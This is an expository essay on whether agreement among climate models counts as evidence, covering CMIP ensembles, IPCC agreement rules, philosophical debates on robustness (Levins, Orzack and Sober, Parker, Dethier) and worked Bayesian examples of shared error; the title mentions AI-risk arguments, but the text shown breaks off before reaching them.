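# Agreement among climate models as evidence, and whether arguments for AI risk can gain similar support

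## What do climate models agree about, and which of their claims are core claims?

Climate models are computer programs that calculate how the air, oceans, land and ice respond to changes such as a rise in carbon dioxide. Research centres around the world run a few dozen large ones, and no two are quite alike. Climate scientists usually run many of them on the same question and tend to trust an answer more when most of the models give it. Philosophers of science call a result robust when several models or methods all give it. They dispute whether robustness across climate models makes a result more credible, because the models share theory, data and often code. The same dispute can arise over any group of imperfect sources that agree, including the arguments and experiments that people offer together to support concern about risks from advanced AI.

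### What a climate model computes

The large models are general circulation models (GCMs), which simulate the movement of air, water and energy over the whole globe. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker describes how they work in *Climate Science* (2024). A GCM divides the atmosphere and the ocean into grid boxes. An atmospheric box is typically about 100 km across, and the model stores one value each for its temperature, its pressure and the wind in each direction. Equations from fluid dynamics and thermodynamics give the change in those values over the next few minutes or hours, based on conditions in the box and its neighbours. The computer solves the equations for every box, moves forward one time step, and repeats the process until it has simulated a century or more. Researchers then calculate statistics from the output, such as a region's average summer temperature over thirty years.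 A GCM can therefore provide information about the climate of the 2080s even though it cannot forecast the weather on any day in that decade. Many current versions, called Earth system models, also simulate the carbon cycle and living things.

A single cloud is far smaller than a box 100 km wide, so the grid cannot represent it. But clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat, so modellers cannot leave them out. Instead, they use a parameterisation, a simplified formula that estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in a box from quantities the model calculates, such as the box's average temperature and humidity. They also parameterise turbulence and rising columns of warm air. These formulas contain numbers that physics and observation only partly determine. Modellers tune the model by adjusting these numbers within the acceptable range until the simulated climate resembles the real one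 in chosen respects.

Different centres write different formulas, and some of the differences matter a great deal. They affect equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), which is the eventual global warming after the carbon dioxide in the air doubles and the climate settles. ECS is the most common one-number summary of how strongly a model responds. To estimate it, modellers abruptly quadruple the carbon dioxide in a simulation, follow the response, and scale the result back to a doubling. *Framing, Context and Methods* (Chen, Rojas and colleagues, 2021) traces the largest single source of spread in the models' ECS to the way fine airborne particles affect cloud droplets. The chapter opens the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

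In most climate models, the ECS is a result of the calculation and not a value the modellers tuned for. This matters because if every centre had adjusted its model until it gave an ECS of 3°C, their agreement would show only that they had all aimed at 3°C. Chen and colleagues report that, of 29 modelling groups in the latest completed round, 25 said they do not tune for ECS and 23 said they do not tune for the observed warming trend. A minority do tune for one or the other, and nearly all groups tune to some shared targets, above all the balance between the energy entering and leaving the top of the atmosphere.

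### Many models, or one model many times

An ensemble is a set of models, or versions of one model, run on the same question. A multi-model ensemble collects GCMs from different centres, with different grids, numerical methods and cloud formulas. A perturbed-parameter ensemble takes one GCM and reruns it with different values for the uncertain numbers in its parameterisations. (Researchers also rerun one unchanged model from slightly different starting weather, which shows how much of a simulated trend is chance fluctuation.)

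This difference affects what agreement could mean. If the formula that turns humidity into cloud cover has the wrong mathematical form, every member of a perturbed-parameter ensemble will share that error, even if the ensemble has thousands of members, whereas a GCM from another centre may use a different formula. But an experimenter who perturbs parameters can choose values that cover their plausible range. Nobody has that control over a multi-model ensemble, which consists of whatever models the centres happen to have built and is usually called an ensemble of opportunity.

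The best-known ensembles of opportunity come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, or CMIP. *An evolving CMIP7 and Fast Track in support of future climate assessment* (Dunne et al., 2025) describes CMIP as developing common experimental protocols for global models and helping to distribute and interpret the output. Each centre runs the same simulations with the same inputs, so differences in the results come from the models and from chance fluctuation. In CMIP6, the phase behind the IPCC's sixth assessment, the compulsory simulations included a control run held at 1850 conditions, a run in which carbon dioxide abruptly quadruples, a run in which it rises by 1% a year, and a run covering 1850 to 2014. Eleven centres or consortia took part in the first phase in the 1990s, 19 in CMIP5 and 28 in CMIP6. CMIP7 is now under way, and Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of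 climate science* puts the expected number at more than 30.

CMIP now includes more models, but they are still not a designed sample. In its chapter on future climate, the IPCC warns that the spread between models' projections accounts for only part of the uncertainty about how to model the climate. The spread cannot include an answer that no centre has built into a model.

### Core claims and revisable estimates

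The core claims of climate science are that added greenhouse gases warm the planet, that people caused the recent warming, and that further emissions will cause more. These claims would hold even if the numerical estimates changed a lot. Other conclusions are estimates that scientists expect to revise, such as the exact value of ECS or the change in rainfall over a particular region. The models in an ensemble can all agree on a core claim while differing widely on these estimates.

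For its 2001 report, the IPCC compared nine climate models region by region in a map whose caption GreenFacts reproduces. The map had a category for regions where at least seven of the nine models agreed on cooling, but no region fell into it. All nine models projected that the world would warm on average, but under the same emissions scenario their estimates of how much differed almost fourfold, from 1.2°C to 4.5°C.

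The claim about the cause of recent warming has the same structure. When researchers simulate the period since the late nineteenth century with only natural factors varying, chiefly the sun and volcanoes, the simulations show far less warming than thermometers recorded. When they add greenhouse gases and other human influences, the simulations roughly follow the record. Simulations with greenhouse gases alone show somewhat too much warming, which fits the cooling effect of the reflective particles that industry also emits. The IPCC now calls human influence on the warming "an established fact", but its estimate of the amount is much less precise. According to Parker, people have likely contributed between 0.8 and 1.3°C since the late nineteenth century. The core claim holds at either end of that range.

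The IPCC's sixth assessment used other evidence as well as the raw ensemble to estimate the warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100. Its very likely range was 0.2 to 1.0°C under a scenario of very low emissions and 2.4 to 4.8°C under one of very high emissions. Both ranges are wide, but they do not overlap, so higher emissions would mean a hotter century wherever the true values lie within them.

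CMIP6 unintentionally tested this distinction. Many of its models projected much more warming than scientists expected, and these "hot models" tended to have an ECS well outside the range that the field had accepted for decades. Climate scientists judged the projections implausible. Several groups checked how well the models reproduced recent temperature trends, found that many of the hot ones did badly, and gave those models less weight or none. This brought the warming estimate most of the way back down after the new models had raised it. The episode gave no reason to doubt that carbon dioxide warms the planet, because the hot and cooler models agreed on that.

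Regional rainfall is harder to project than temperature, and models may disagree even on whether it will increase or decrease. Whether a projected change counts as robust can also depend on the size of the area. The IPCC's *Atlas*, the part of the assessment that maps regional change, gives the example of the heaviest five-day rainfall in South Asia late this century under high emissions. The projected change counts as robust when averaged over South Asia, but not at single grid points, because local rainfall varies so much from one period to another.

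A core claim has to survive changes to the models, such as a better treatment of clouds or of the paths of storms. It can do so in large part because basic physics, observations and evidence from past climates also support it. Some claims about the direction of change don't meet this standard. For example, a better treatment of clouds or storm paths could reverse a prediction that a particular region will get drier, even though the prediction doesn't include a number.

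### How scientists use agreement

Appeals to agreement are common in the research literature. In *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010) surveyed six leading climate journals from 1990 onwards and found 118 articles that relied on agreement between models to inspire confidence in their results. They call the survey rough, and they do not compare the 118 with the total number of modelling papers in those journals, so it cannot show what share of the field reasons this way. Their examples include a study in which 18 of 19 GCMs projected a drier southwestern United States over the coming century, and the IPCC's 2007 report, which described the models as "unanimous" in predicting substantial warming and listed this as a reason for believing them, along with observed changes and reconstructions of past climates.

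Agreement between successive generations of models serves a similar purpose. *Robustness and uncertainties in the new CMIP5 climate model projections* (Knutti and Sedláček, 2013) found that, after accounting for different emissions scenarios, the CMIP5 models projected global temperature changes remarkably similar to those of their predecessors. The IPCC has also compared ensembles by mapping how many of five multi-model ensembles had a central estimate showing significant drying or wetting in each region if the world warmed 2°C above pre-industrial levels.

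The most visible use is on the IPCC's maps of future climate, where a formal rule decides which points the reader sees in plain colour. In the sixth assessment a point had to pass two tests:

- at least 80% of the models agree on the sign of the change, for instance that rainfall increases;
- at least 66% of the models show a change larger than natural variability.

With 35 models, that means at least 28 agree on the direction of the change and at least 24 show a change that stands out from the background. Diagonal lines mark places where too few models show a large enough change. Crossed lines mark places where enough models do, but too few agree on its direction.

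The second test needs a measure of how much the climate drifts by itself. Modellers take it from the control simulation, in which human influence stays fixed. They compute averages over successive 20-year periods and find their standard deviation, σ. The threshold a change must exceed is

γ = √2 × 1.645 × σ.

The factor √2 appears because a projected change is the difference between two 20-year averages, and both fluctuate. The factor 1.645 corresponds to a confidence level of 90%. If the 20-year averages at some location have a standard deviation of 0.1°C, a model's warming there has to exceed about 0.23°C to count. The threshold differs between models because their simulated climates fluctuate by different amounts.

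Without this test, the map would be misleading. *Mapping model agreement on future climate projections* (Tebaldi, Arblaster and Knutti, 2011) showed that measures of agreement that ignore natural variability misrepresent the degree of consensus wherever the change is small compared with that variability. If the real change in rainfall is close to zero, about half the models will show a slight increase and half a slight decrease. Counting only the direction of change will make the models appear to disagree, even though they all show little change.

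The 80% agreement threshold is a convention. The IPCC's fifth assessment used 90%, and two later special reports used only 66%. For the sixth assessment, the IPCC rejected 90% as too strict for rainfall and 66% because it did not want to communicate weak confidence. It noted that 80% was already common in regional studies. It also counted every model equally, since there was no settled way to correct for shared components. Changing these conventions would change the maps even if the evidence stayed the same. On the current maps, temperature meets the threshold at a great many points and rainfall at far fewer.

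A pass doesn't come with a probability either. Parker points out that the IPCC shows where this agreement occurs but claims no particular significance for it as evidence. The fifth assessment had said that no one can derive a likelihood from agreement without also considering how far the models depend on one another and how well they capture the relevant processes. Readers often infer one anyway. When the IPCC does assign a probability to ensemble results, by default it takes the range that holds the central 90% of the models' projections and says only that the truth is "likely" to lie inside it, meaning a chance of at least 66%. The size of that reduction is also a judgement, and Parker asks why the IPCC lowers the likelihood by one category and not by two.

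This caution is warranted because every one of the models is false in detail, as its makers know. Pirtle and colleagues mention a GCM from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in which the land is only 3.5 metres deep. They add that modellers commonly treat air and water as continuous substances, though both consist of particles. The cloud formulas are approximations by design. Yet the models often give the same answer, and more often than chance would explain. If 35 models each picked a sign by an independent coin toss, 28 or more would match only about once in 2,000 tries. The models may agree because they all contain the same correct physics or because they all contain the same mistakes, and counting the models on each side can't distinguish between these explanations.

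## Why would agreement among imperfect models count as evidence?

The philosophical debate about this question grew out of population biology. In the 1960s the ecologist Richard Levins wanted to understand how species evolve while their numbers and surroundings are also changing. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he estimated that a faithful model would need perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and measurements of hundreds of quantities, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Computers of the day could not have solved the equations, and the answer would have been too complicated to interpret. Biologists therefore had to simplify, but then they could not easily tell whether a result came from the biology in the model or from the simplifications.

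Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models all produce similar results, biologists have what Levins called a robust theorem, and "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, the phrase echoes old advice to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers to look for the truth where the papers' independent lies overlap.

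One of Levins's robust theorems holds that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they tolerate a wide range of conditions. Levins reached this result with each of three models. The first two ignore genes; one has separate habitats and the other has a continuous range of conditions. The third tracks the inheritance of a single gene with two variants.

Levins also gave an example of agreement that should not count as evidence. The standard equation for a population that grows towards a limit implies that species which multiply faster have smaller populations on average, and so does a quite different model of many predators and prey. In both models, the number that speeds a population's recovery from a low point also speeds its crash from a high one. Levins traced the shared result to this artefact, which nobody intended when defining the number. Adding a term for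 extra predation to the first model can reverse the result.

In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea from biological models to any case where people reach the same conclusion by several routes. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, quotes a later summary of the reasoning, which is that it would be a remarkable coincidence if separate and independent routes led to the same conclusion and the conclusion matched nothing real. The argument depends heavily on the routes being independent. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023), in a handbook chapter on robustness, report that critics mostly attack this condition, and that some think the evidential value of robustness will always turn out to be illusory.

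### Does comparing models add any data?

The best-known objection comes from the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober. Their paper *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993) complained that Levins seemed to offer a way of confirming a claim without looking at the world. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) sets out their argument. Suppose that every model in a set implies some result R. If scientists know that at least one of the models is true, R must be true. If they know that all the models are false, or don't know whether any is true, R may still be false. Scientists compare models because all of them are simplified and so, strictly speaking, false. Agreement therefore guarantees R only when scientists know that at least one of the models is true, which is hardly ever the case.

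Imperfect models can provide evidence for a conclusion without proving it. A thermometer that always reads half a degree too high is wrong every time, but its readings are still good evidence of a heatwave.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that most scientific models are partly true and partly false, and that the problem is to find out what follows from the true part. Let C be the core that all the models share, and let V₁, V₂ and so on be the parts that vary. Each model combines C with one of the V's, and each implies R:

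(C and V₁) or (C and V₂) or (C and V₃) … implies R.

If the V's cover every admissible alternative, then C alone implies R. If they cover only some, a wider range of V's still gives biologists more confidence that C implies R. Scientists rely on observation when they choose the core and the plausible variations, and again when they test the predictions.

Weisberg gives a case that a reader can check by hand. In the simplest model of predators and prey, r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate at which predators catch prey, and b the rate at which they turn prey into offspring. The long-run averages are r/a for the predators and m/(ab) for the prey, so the ratio of predators to prey is

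ρ = rb/m.

A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m. It therefore lowers ρ and leaves relatively more prey. Now change the model by giving the prey a maximum population K. The ratio becomes

ρ = r(abK − m)/(aKm),

which also falls when r falls or m rises. The first model also had populations that rise and fall for ever in a regular cycle, and that feature disappears with the change. The pesticide result survives this change and others, and ecologists call it the Volterra principle.

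The models support a conditional claim. If the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators, and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey, then, other things being equal, a general pesticide favours the prey. Researchers still have to find out whether a real population meets the condition. Defenders of robustness mostly accept this. Kuorikoski et al. deny that modelling without new data could be a method of empirical confirmation. The philosopher Aki Lehtinen grants that Orzack and Sober are right about direct evidence for R, but notes that evidence for the models' many other results may support R indirectly.

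I think of Levins's reply as moving support around.

If physicists have measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and models that combine those measurements with every plausible treatment of clouds all predict warming, then their agreement means that evidence for the measurements is also evidence for warming. The weakest assumption is that the models cover every plausible treatment, because an ensemble of opportunity may not.

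### Are models like separate measurements?

The standard example of convincing agreement comes from experiments on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed standard amount of a substance (about 6 × 10²³). *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd 2014) recounts how the physicist Jean Perrin established the number by thirteen distinct methods in the early twentieth century. The results converged, and scientists thought this too unlikely a coincidence unless the number described something real. The methods had different possible sources of error. For example, one method used the drift of tiny grains suspended in a liquid, and a fault in that work would not have affected a method that used no grains. Lloyd notes that climate models are not independent in this sense, and that many are variants of one another.

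Some philosophers think models differ in kind from measurements. Nancy Cartwright argued in 1991 that different models are alternative ways of doing the same thing and often contradict one another, whereas two instruments can both be right. Harris illustrates the difference with bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person's weight explains the agreement because it acts on each scale. The climate of 2080 does not act on a computer model in 2026. So even if the models' shared conclusion is true, its truth does not by itself explain why models with false assumptions all reached it.

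Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, argues instead that agreement between models supports a conclusion under the same conditions as agreement between experiments. If a radar gun shows that a dropped object is moving at about 10 metres per second after one second, that is evidence of its speed, provided the gun works. A calculation that gives the same speed is also evidence, provided the model is sound. The rule for combining evidence contains only probabilities, with no term for the kind of source.

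That rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. A ratio above 1 supports H. Multiplying the earlier odds on H by the ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 3 turns even odds into odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. For two reports, E₁ and E₂, Dethier gives the formula

LR(E₁ and E₂) = LR(E₁) × LR(E₂) × S(E₁, E₂ | H) / S(E₁, E₂ | not H).

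Here S is the probability that both reports occur, divided by what that probability would be if the reports were unrelated. S is 1 for unrelated reports and greater than 1 when one report makes the other more likely. If two sources tend to make the same mistake, S is large when H is false, which makes the combined ratio smaller.

The formula answers Cartwright's point because S concerns the models' reports, not their assumptions. Two models can contain contradictory equations for clouds and both be right that the planet will warm. Harris's point is harder to dismiss, because the formula needs the probability that a model reports H when H is true, and scientists must have some reason to think this is higher than the probability that it reports H when H is false. Dethier suggests that the reason could come from the past empirical research used to build the model, since the report reveals that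 this research supports H in a way nobody had noticed. That is plausible for a model built on well-tested physics, but much less so for one whose result depends on a convenient guess.

Few philosophers side with Dethier, though Jonah Schupbach does. Schupbach explains robustness in terms of the rival explanations it rules out. Dethier accepts that experiments generally provide stronger confirmation than models do, but treats this as a difference of degree. Philosophers have tended to compare the best experimental case, Perrin's, with modelling cases where the models hardly vary.

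### How much is unanimous agreement worth?

Suppose that each of several models reports either H or not-H, and that each is right 95% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, one report of H has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19. Two have a ratio of 19², or 361, and five have a ratio of about 2.5 million. (The simplest jury theorems, which concern the chance that a majority is right, also assume unrelated errors.)

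Now add a 10% chance of a shared error that makes every model report H, whether or not H is true. Let s be the chance of the shared error, p the accuracy of each model without it, and n the number of models. The models can be unanimous for H because the shared error is present, or because it is absent and each model separately reports H. Adding the two possibilities gives

LR(n) = [s + (1 − s)pⁿ] / [s + (1 − s)(1 − p)ⁿ].

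For two models, the numerator is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95² = 0.912 and the denominator is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.102, so the ratio is about 8.9. The last two columns of the table assume H started with a probability of 50%.

| Models, all reporting H | Ratio if errors are unrelated | Ratio with a 10% chance of shared error | Probability of H | Probability of the shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 6.6 | 87% | 18% |
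| 2 | 361 | 8.9 | 90% | 20% |
| 5 | about 2.5 million | 8.0 | 89% | 22% |
| 20 | about 4 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 | 81% | 38% |

The ratio can never exceed 10. Its numerator is a probability, so it is at most 1, and its denominator is at least 0.1, because even when H is false there is a 10% chance that the shared error makes all the models report H. In general, the limit is 1/s, where s is the chance of the shared error. Only a lower chance of shared error would raise this limit. Even if every model were always right in the absence of that error, the ratio would be exactly 10.

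The decline after two models has a different cause. When H is true and there is no shared error, each model still has a 5% chance of dissenting, so twenty models will all report H only about 36% of the time. With the shared error, they will always all report H. A long run of unanimous reports therefore makes the shared error more probable, and if the error is present, the reports are not evidence about H. As the number of models grows, the ratio falls towards 1, the value at which unanimity would provide no support for H.

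The ceiling and the decline both apply when the shared error produces agreement more dependably than the truth does. If the shared error instead makes each model report H only 90% of the time, which is less often than a sound model reports a true H, unanimity is evidence against the shared error. The ratio for twenty unanimous models is then about 27.5, and more models that agree would raise it further.

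Dethier's formula gives the same answer for two models. Each report alone has a ratio of 6.6, and multiplying the two ratios gives about 43. But if H is false and one model reports H, the chance that the other does too rises from 14.5% to about 70%. Correcting for this means multiplying by about 0.21, which reduces 43 to 8.9.

Perrin's methods show how to get past the ceiling. Suppose a second pair of sources also has a 10% chance of a shared error, but one unrelated to the first pair's. The second pair has a ratio of 8.9 too, so the two pairs together have a ratio of about 80. Adding eighteen models of the original kind to the first pair would instead have lowered its ratio from 8.9 to 4.2.

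### Published cases where more agreement means less confidence

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect in *Too good to be true* using an imaginary Roman pot. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive 70% of the time if the pot is British and 30% if it is Italian. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element during production, and those test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If every test is positive, confidence that the pot is British peaks after five tests and then falls back towards 50%.

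Gunn and colleagues applied the same reasoning to police line-ups. They used error rates from experiments in which witnesses picked a guilty suspect 52% of the time and, by the researchers' estimate, an innocent one about 13% of the time. If 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges condemned him. Ordinary capital cases had 23 judges, and in their line-up model the probability of guilt after a unanimous verdict from that many is barely above chance.

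These results assume that a biased line-up or contaminated pot provides no information. Gunn and colleagues also consider a contaminated test that is much less accurate but still informative. In that case, confidence drops as contamination becomes the likelier explanation, but eventually rises again because even a poor test is informative after enough repetitions. A shared flaw in climate models could be similar if it distorts their response to carbon dioxide but their results still depend on it.

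An earlier paper, *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann 2002), compared evidence from one source with evidence from several. In its model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives positive reports at random, with a fixed probability. A second positive report from the same instrument, about a different consequence of the hypothesis, can lower confidence in the hypothesis. For example, an instrument might have a 20% chance of being reliable and otherwise report positive 90% of the time. Each consequence might have a 30% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. One positive report would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, but two together would have a ratio of only about 1.02. Confidence falls because the second report mostly suggests that the instrument is unreliable.

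They also found that two matching reports from one instrument can be better evidence than one report from each of two independent instruments. This happens when the instrument is probably unreliable and an unreliable one would rarely give a positive report. Two positives in a row then suggest that the instrument works after all.

That second finding depends on assuming that an unreliable instrument behaves randomly. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, assumed a systematic bias instead, as in the worked example above, and found that independent sources regained their advantage over a single shared one. But exceptions returned once sources could be partly independent, as climate models usually are. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found further exceptions, some where the sources were probably reliable. They conclude that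 the principle that more varied evidence confirms more strongly is at best a rule of thumb.

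## Does agreement in today's ensembles make a forecast likely to be true?

In one of Wendy Parker's examples, 17 climate models ran under the same emissions scenario, and all of them forecast between 1 and 2°C of warming by 2050. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) set out arguments for three possible benefits of such agreement and found that none of the arguments works for today's models when the hypothesis is an interesting one. The first possible benefit is that agreement might show that the forecast is probably true. The second is that it might justify much more confidence than scientists had before, even if the forecast stays uncertain. The third is that it might protect their case if one of their assumptions turns out to be wrong.

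Parker calls a hypothesis interesting if scientists want to investigate it and do not already consider it very likely or very unlikely. Most of these hypotheses concern the amount of change, or change in a particular region, several decades from now. The core claims are not interesting in this sense, because other evidence already supports them, so Parker's doubts do not apply to them.

Let H be the claim that warming by 2050 under this scenario will be between 1 and 2°C. A model indicates H if its simulated warming falls in that range, and an ensemble agrees on H if all its models indicate H.

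### Is at least one of the models right?

Orzack and Sober pointed out that agreement guarantees a result only if one of the models is true. But a model that is false in detail can still give the right answer about H, so Parker considers a weaker argument:

1. It is likely that at least one of the 17 models indicates correctly whether H is true.
2. All 17 models indicate that H is true.
3. So H is likely to be true.

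The conclusion follows from the premises, and the output shows that the second premise is true, but the first, which Parker calls likely adequacy, fails. Scientists could support that premise with the ensemble's past record, or by showing that the ensemble includes so many plausible ways of representing the climate that at least one is probably good enough.

To support a forecast on which all the models agree, an ensemble's record has to show how often its unanimous answers were right. When models disagree about a yes-or-no question, some of them must be right, so they can all be wrong only when they are unanimous. Suppose an ensemble has answered 100 such questions. It was split on 80 and unanimous on 20, and 5 of its unanimous answers were wrong. Its unanimous answers were therefore right only 75% of the time, although at least one model was right on 95% of the questions. The 95% figure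 may seem to support likely adequacy strongly, but the 75% figure is the relevant one for H, because the models agree on H.

Parker contrasts climate projections with forecasts of eclipses and weather, where scientists can meet conditions like this one. Astronomers have checked eclipse predictions for centuries, and the theory behind them omits almost nothing important. Weather centres run ensembles every day and soon learn what happened, so within a few years they have a long record of how often the real weather fell inside the ensemble's range. They can also look separately at the days when all the forecasts agreed.

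Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050. Good global observations go back little more than a century, so there are few separate periods of several decades to test the models against. Modellers have also already used some of those observations to build and tune their models. The models make known errors when simulating the past climate. The 17 models were also an ensemble of opportunity, meaning a collection of whatever models were available, so there is no particular reason to expect that one of them must be right about H.

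### Should scientists at least be more confident?

A forecast can gain support without becoming likely to be true. Lehtinen thinks many criticisms of robustness are fair if its defenders claim that agreement makes a result highly probable, but argues that agreement only has to make the result more probable. Parker tested this weaker claim too, using three arguments.

The Bayesian argument is that the agreement has a high likelihood ratio, meaning that it is much more probable if H is true than if H is false. Suppose scientists start at 50% confidence in H and think there is a 60% chance that all 17 models would indicate H if it were true. If the chance of the same agreement when H is false is only 5%, their confidence should rise to 92%. If that chance is 30%, their confidence should rise only to 67%, and if it is 60%, their confidence should stay at 50%.

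Parker objects that scientists have no good grounds for thinking this chance is small. Today's models all omit some processes that may matter, and they simplify others in similar ways. Tests against observations also show that when one model makes an error, others are more likely to make the same one. If the real warming turned out to be 2.3°C, a shared omission could easily have kept all 17 models below 2°C.

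Showing that each model is fairly reliable by itself would not be enough. Suppose every model is right about H 60% of the time, whether H is true or false. When H is true, the models' errors are independent, so all 17 indicate H only about once in 5,900 tries. When H is false, the models all err together, so all 17 wrongly indicate H 40% of the time. Unanimous support for H would then be strong evidence against it, even though support from any one model would be evidence for it. This case is extreme, but it shows why Parker wants information about the models' joint errors.

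Another argument uses the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. The theorem applies to voters who answer a yes-or-no question, make independent errors, and all have the same chance of being right, which must be above 50%. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 17 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 80% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 34% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

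Climate scientists make the same comparison when they call weighting all models equally "model democracy". But Parker finds both of the theorem's premises doubtful for climate models. The evidence that the models share errors counts against independence. Later versions of the theorem allow limited dependence, but they still require voters to be right more often than not on average. Scientists usually don't know whether the models meet that standard for an interesting hypothesis.

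In the sampling argument, scientists treat the 17 models as a random sample from a larger set, the best models they could build with current knowledge. If all 17 indicate H, scientists could say with 95% confidence that at least 84% of the larger set does too. They could then argue that their confidence in H should follow what most of the best models indicate.

But nobody drew these models at random, and some centres contributed several versions of one model. It is also unclear which models belong to the larger set, or whether the share of them that indicates H has a definite value. Even from a perfect sample, scientists would learn only about other models. If current knowledge lacks something important about clouds, all the best models people could build with it might be wrong.

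### Agreement as a back-up

Parker's last argument comes from Staley's *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* (2004), which separates the strength of evidence from its security. Strength is the degree to which the data support a hypothesis, and security is how well the claim to have that evidence would survive if one of the assumptions behind it were false. A single experiment can provide strong but insecure evidence if the result depends entirely on one instrument working properly.

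Staley compares the scientist to an engineer who needs only 60% of the available material to build safe pilings for a bridge. The engineer can use the rest to reinforce those pilings or to build extra ones. Likewise, a scientist can use a second result to support the assumptions behind the first, or keep it as a backup that rests on different assumptions. If the first result proves worthless, the scientist still has evidence for the hypothesis.

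Agreement does not always provide this protection, as Staley shows with particle detectors. Suppose two detectors work on different physical principles and both give a signal. If the second is so noisy that it gives a signal half the time when no particle is present, its signal is no evidence that the first detector works. In another case, both detectors work well, but stray radiation gets through the shield they share and sets off both. Staley therefore recommends checking that the sources do not also agree when the thing they are supposed to detect is absent.

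Climate models pass a simple version of this check, since the recent warming largely disappears from their simulations when only the sun and volcanoes vary. This helps support the claim that greenhouse gases cause warming. It gives much less support to H, because scientists cannot make the real climate warm by 2.5°C by 2050 and see whether the models still predict between 1 and 2°C.

The back-up argument has two premises when applied to climate models. Each model's result must be evidence for H if the assumptions behind it are true, and the assumptions behind one result must be able to hold when those behind another fail. The second premise is fairly easy to meet in part, because if one model's cloud formula is inadequate, a model with a different formula might still be sound. The first is harder to establish, because according to Parker, scientists mostly don't know what an individual result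 is worth as evidence when the hypothesis is about long-term change and is still open. Parker doesn't claim that such a result counts against H. The models' results may together support H, but scientists can't be sure that they do.

### Does the trouble lie with the models or with the question?

In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier accepts that agreement rarely settles questions at the frontier of climate research, but disagrees with Parker about why. Dethier argues that agreement is good evidence for choosing between hypotheses that exclude one another, even when the models are poor, but that most frontier questions involve hypotheses that can both be true, where agreement does little to help.

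Suppose ten models all put ECS between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and each was only 1.5 times as likely to do so if the true value is inside that range as if it is outside. One such result is very weak evidence, but if the models' errors were unrelated, the ten together would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Dethier then supposes that the models share so many errors that their clustering is five times better explained by the true value being outside the range. That reduces the ratio to about 12, which is still enough to raise a person's confidence that ECS is inside the range from 50% to 92%.

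The result depends on the assumed factor of five. A ratio of about 12 is possible only if the chance of all ten models putting ECS inside the range when it is actually outside is at most about 9%. Anyone who thinks a shared mistake is more likely than that will get a probability below 92%. The chance of shared error limits how strongly any unanimous result can support a forecast in the same way.

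Dethier argues that the models probably aren't so bad, because omissions and simplifications usually widen a model's margin of error without making it point away from the truth. Agreement would count against H only if something more specific had gone wrong. For example, every model might omit a process that would add 3°C to ECS, so that an estimate of 2°C would really suggest 5°C. Some regional models have had this kind of error, underestimating warming because they left out how plants respond to carbon dioxide. But scientists test global models heavily, and those models tend to disagree with each other when they are wrong. Dethier thinks scientists would probably have noticed if the models were more likely to agree on falsehoods than on truths.

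This is a reasonable case for some increase in confidence, but it does not show that the agreed answer is likely to be true. Suppose the real changes in rainfall across a group of regions are spread evenly between a decrease of 2% and an increase of 6%, and all the models share an error that makes them too dry by 4 percentage points. They will all predict less rain wherever the real change is below +4%. A quarter of all the regions get drier, compared with a third of the regions where the models predict drying. The agreement is therefore evidence of drying, as Dethier would expect, but the prediction of drying is wrong in two-thirds of the regions where the models make it.

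Dethier concludes that a cautious person may suspend judgement about whether agreement among climate models is evidence, but that the usual complaints about the models don't force anyone to.

### Ranges that overlap

Suppose we ask which range scientists should give for ECS, and two of the candidates are 1.5 to 4.5°C and 1.0 to 5.0°C. Any model whose ECS is in the narrow range is also in the wide one. If all the models agree on the narrow range, they agree on both, so their agreement gives no reason to prefer either.

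The estimates themselves can give a reason. In the table below, scientists start with a 60% probability that ECS is in the narrow range, 20% that it is in the extra parts of the wide range, and 20% that it is outside the wide range. In one case, all the estimates are near 3°C. Compared with an ECS outside the wide range, I assume that an ECS in the narrow range makes such estimates ten times as likely, and one in the extra parts makes them twice as likely. In the other case, all the estimates are just below 4.5°C, and I assume the multiples are five and ten.

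| | In the narrow range | In the extra parts of the wide range | Elsewhere | Narrow range's share of the wide range's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before running the models | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| All estimates near 3°C | 91% | 6% | 3% | 94% |
| All estimates just below 4.5°C | 58% | 38% | 4% | 60% |

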